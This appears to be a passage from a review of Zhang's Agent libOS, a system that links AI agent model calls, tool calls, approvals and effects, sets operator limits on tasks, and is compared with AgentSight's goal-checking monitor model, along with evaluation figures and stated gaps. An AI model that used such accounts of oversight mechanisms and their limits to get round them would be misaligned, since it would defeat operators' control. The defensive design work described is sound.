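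The evidence links model calls, tool calls, approvals and effects. Zhang states that a complete set of links does not show that an action was safe or that the model reasoned correctly. For the same reason, the system never removes a label just because the model seems not to have used the data. AgentSight, by contrast, has a second model judge whether an agent's actions fit its stated goal. Agent libOS includes an optional classifier, but its findings can only prevent an automatic approval or send a request to a person, not supply a missing permission.

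The operator can also set a limit on each task's effects, data and resources. When the agent starts a child process, the child may get the same limit or a narrower one. The limit can express the task's scope, but only if the operator sets it. Without a limit, the system records the permissions granted at the start but does not prevent the operator from extending them later.

Refusing to guess means that labels accumulate as the agent reads, and people have to approve more releases, including harmless ones. Zhang's evaluation gives little idea of how often this would happen in daily use. In 33 scripted tasks, the system allowed no unauthorised effects and wrongly refused no permitted ones. With a real model, all 12 workflow runs were safe and achieved their goals. Zhang presents these figures as descriptions of one configuration, not as general rates.

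The system also relies on someone else to catch mistakes within the permitted scope. In run C, an auditor could follow a complete set of links from the user's request through the contract to Dana's email, but would still have to open the contract to find that the notice period is thirty days.
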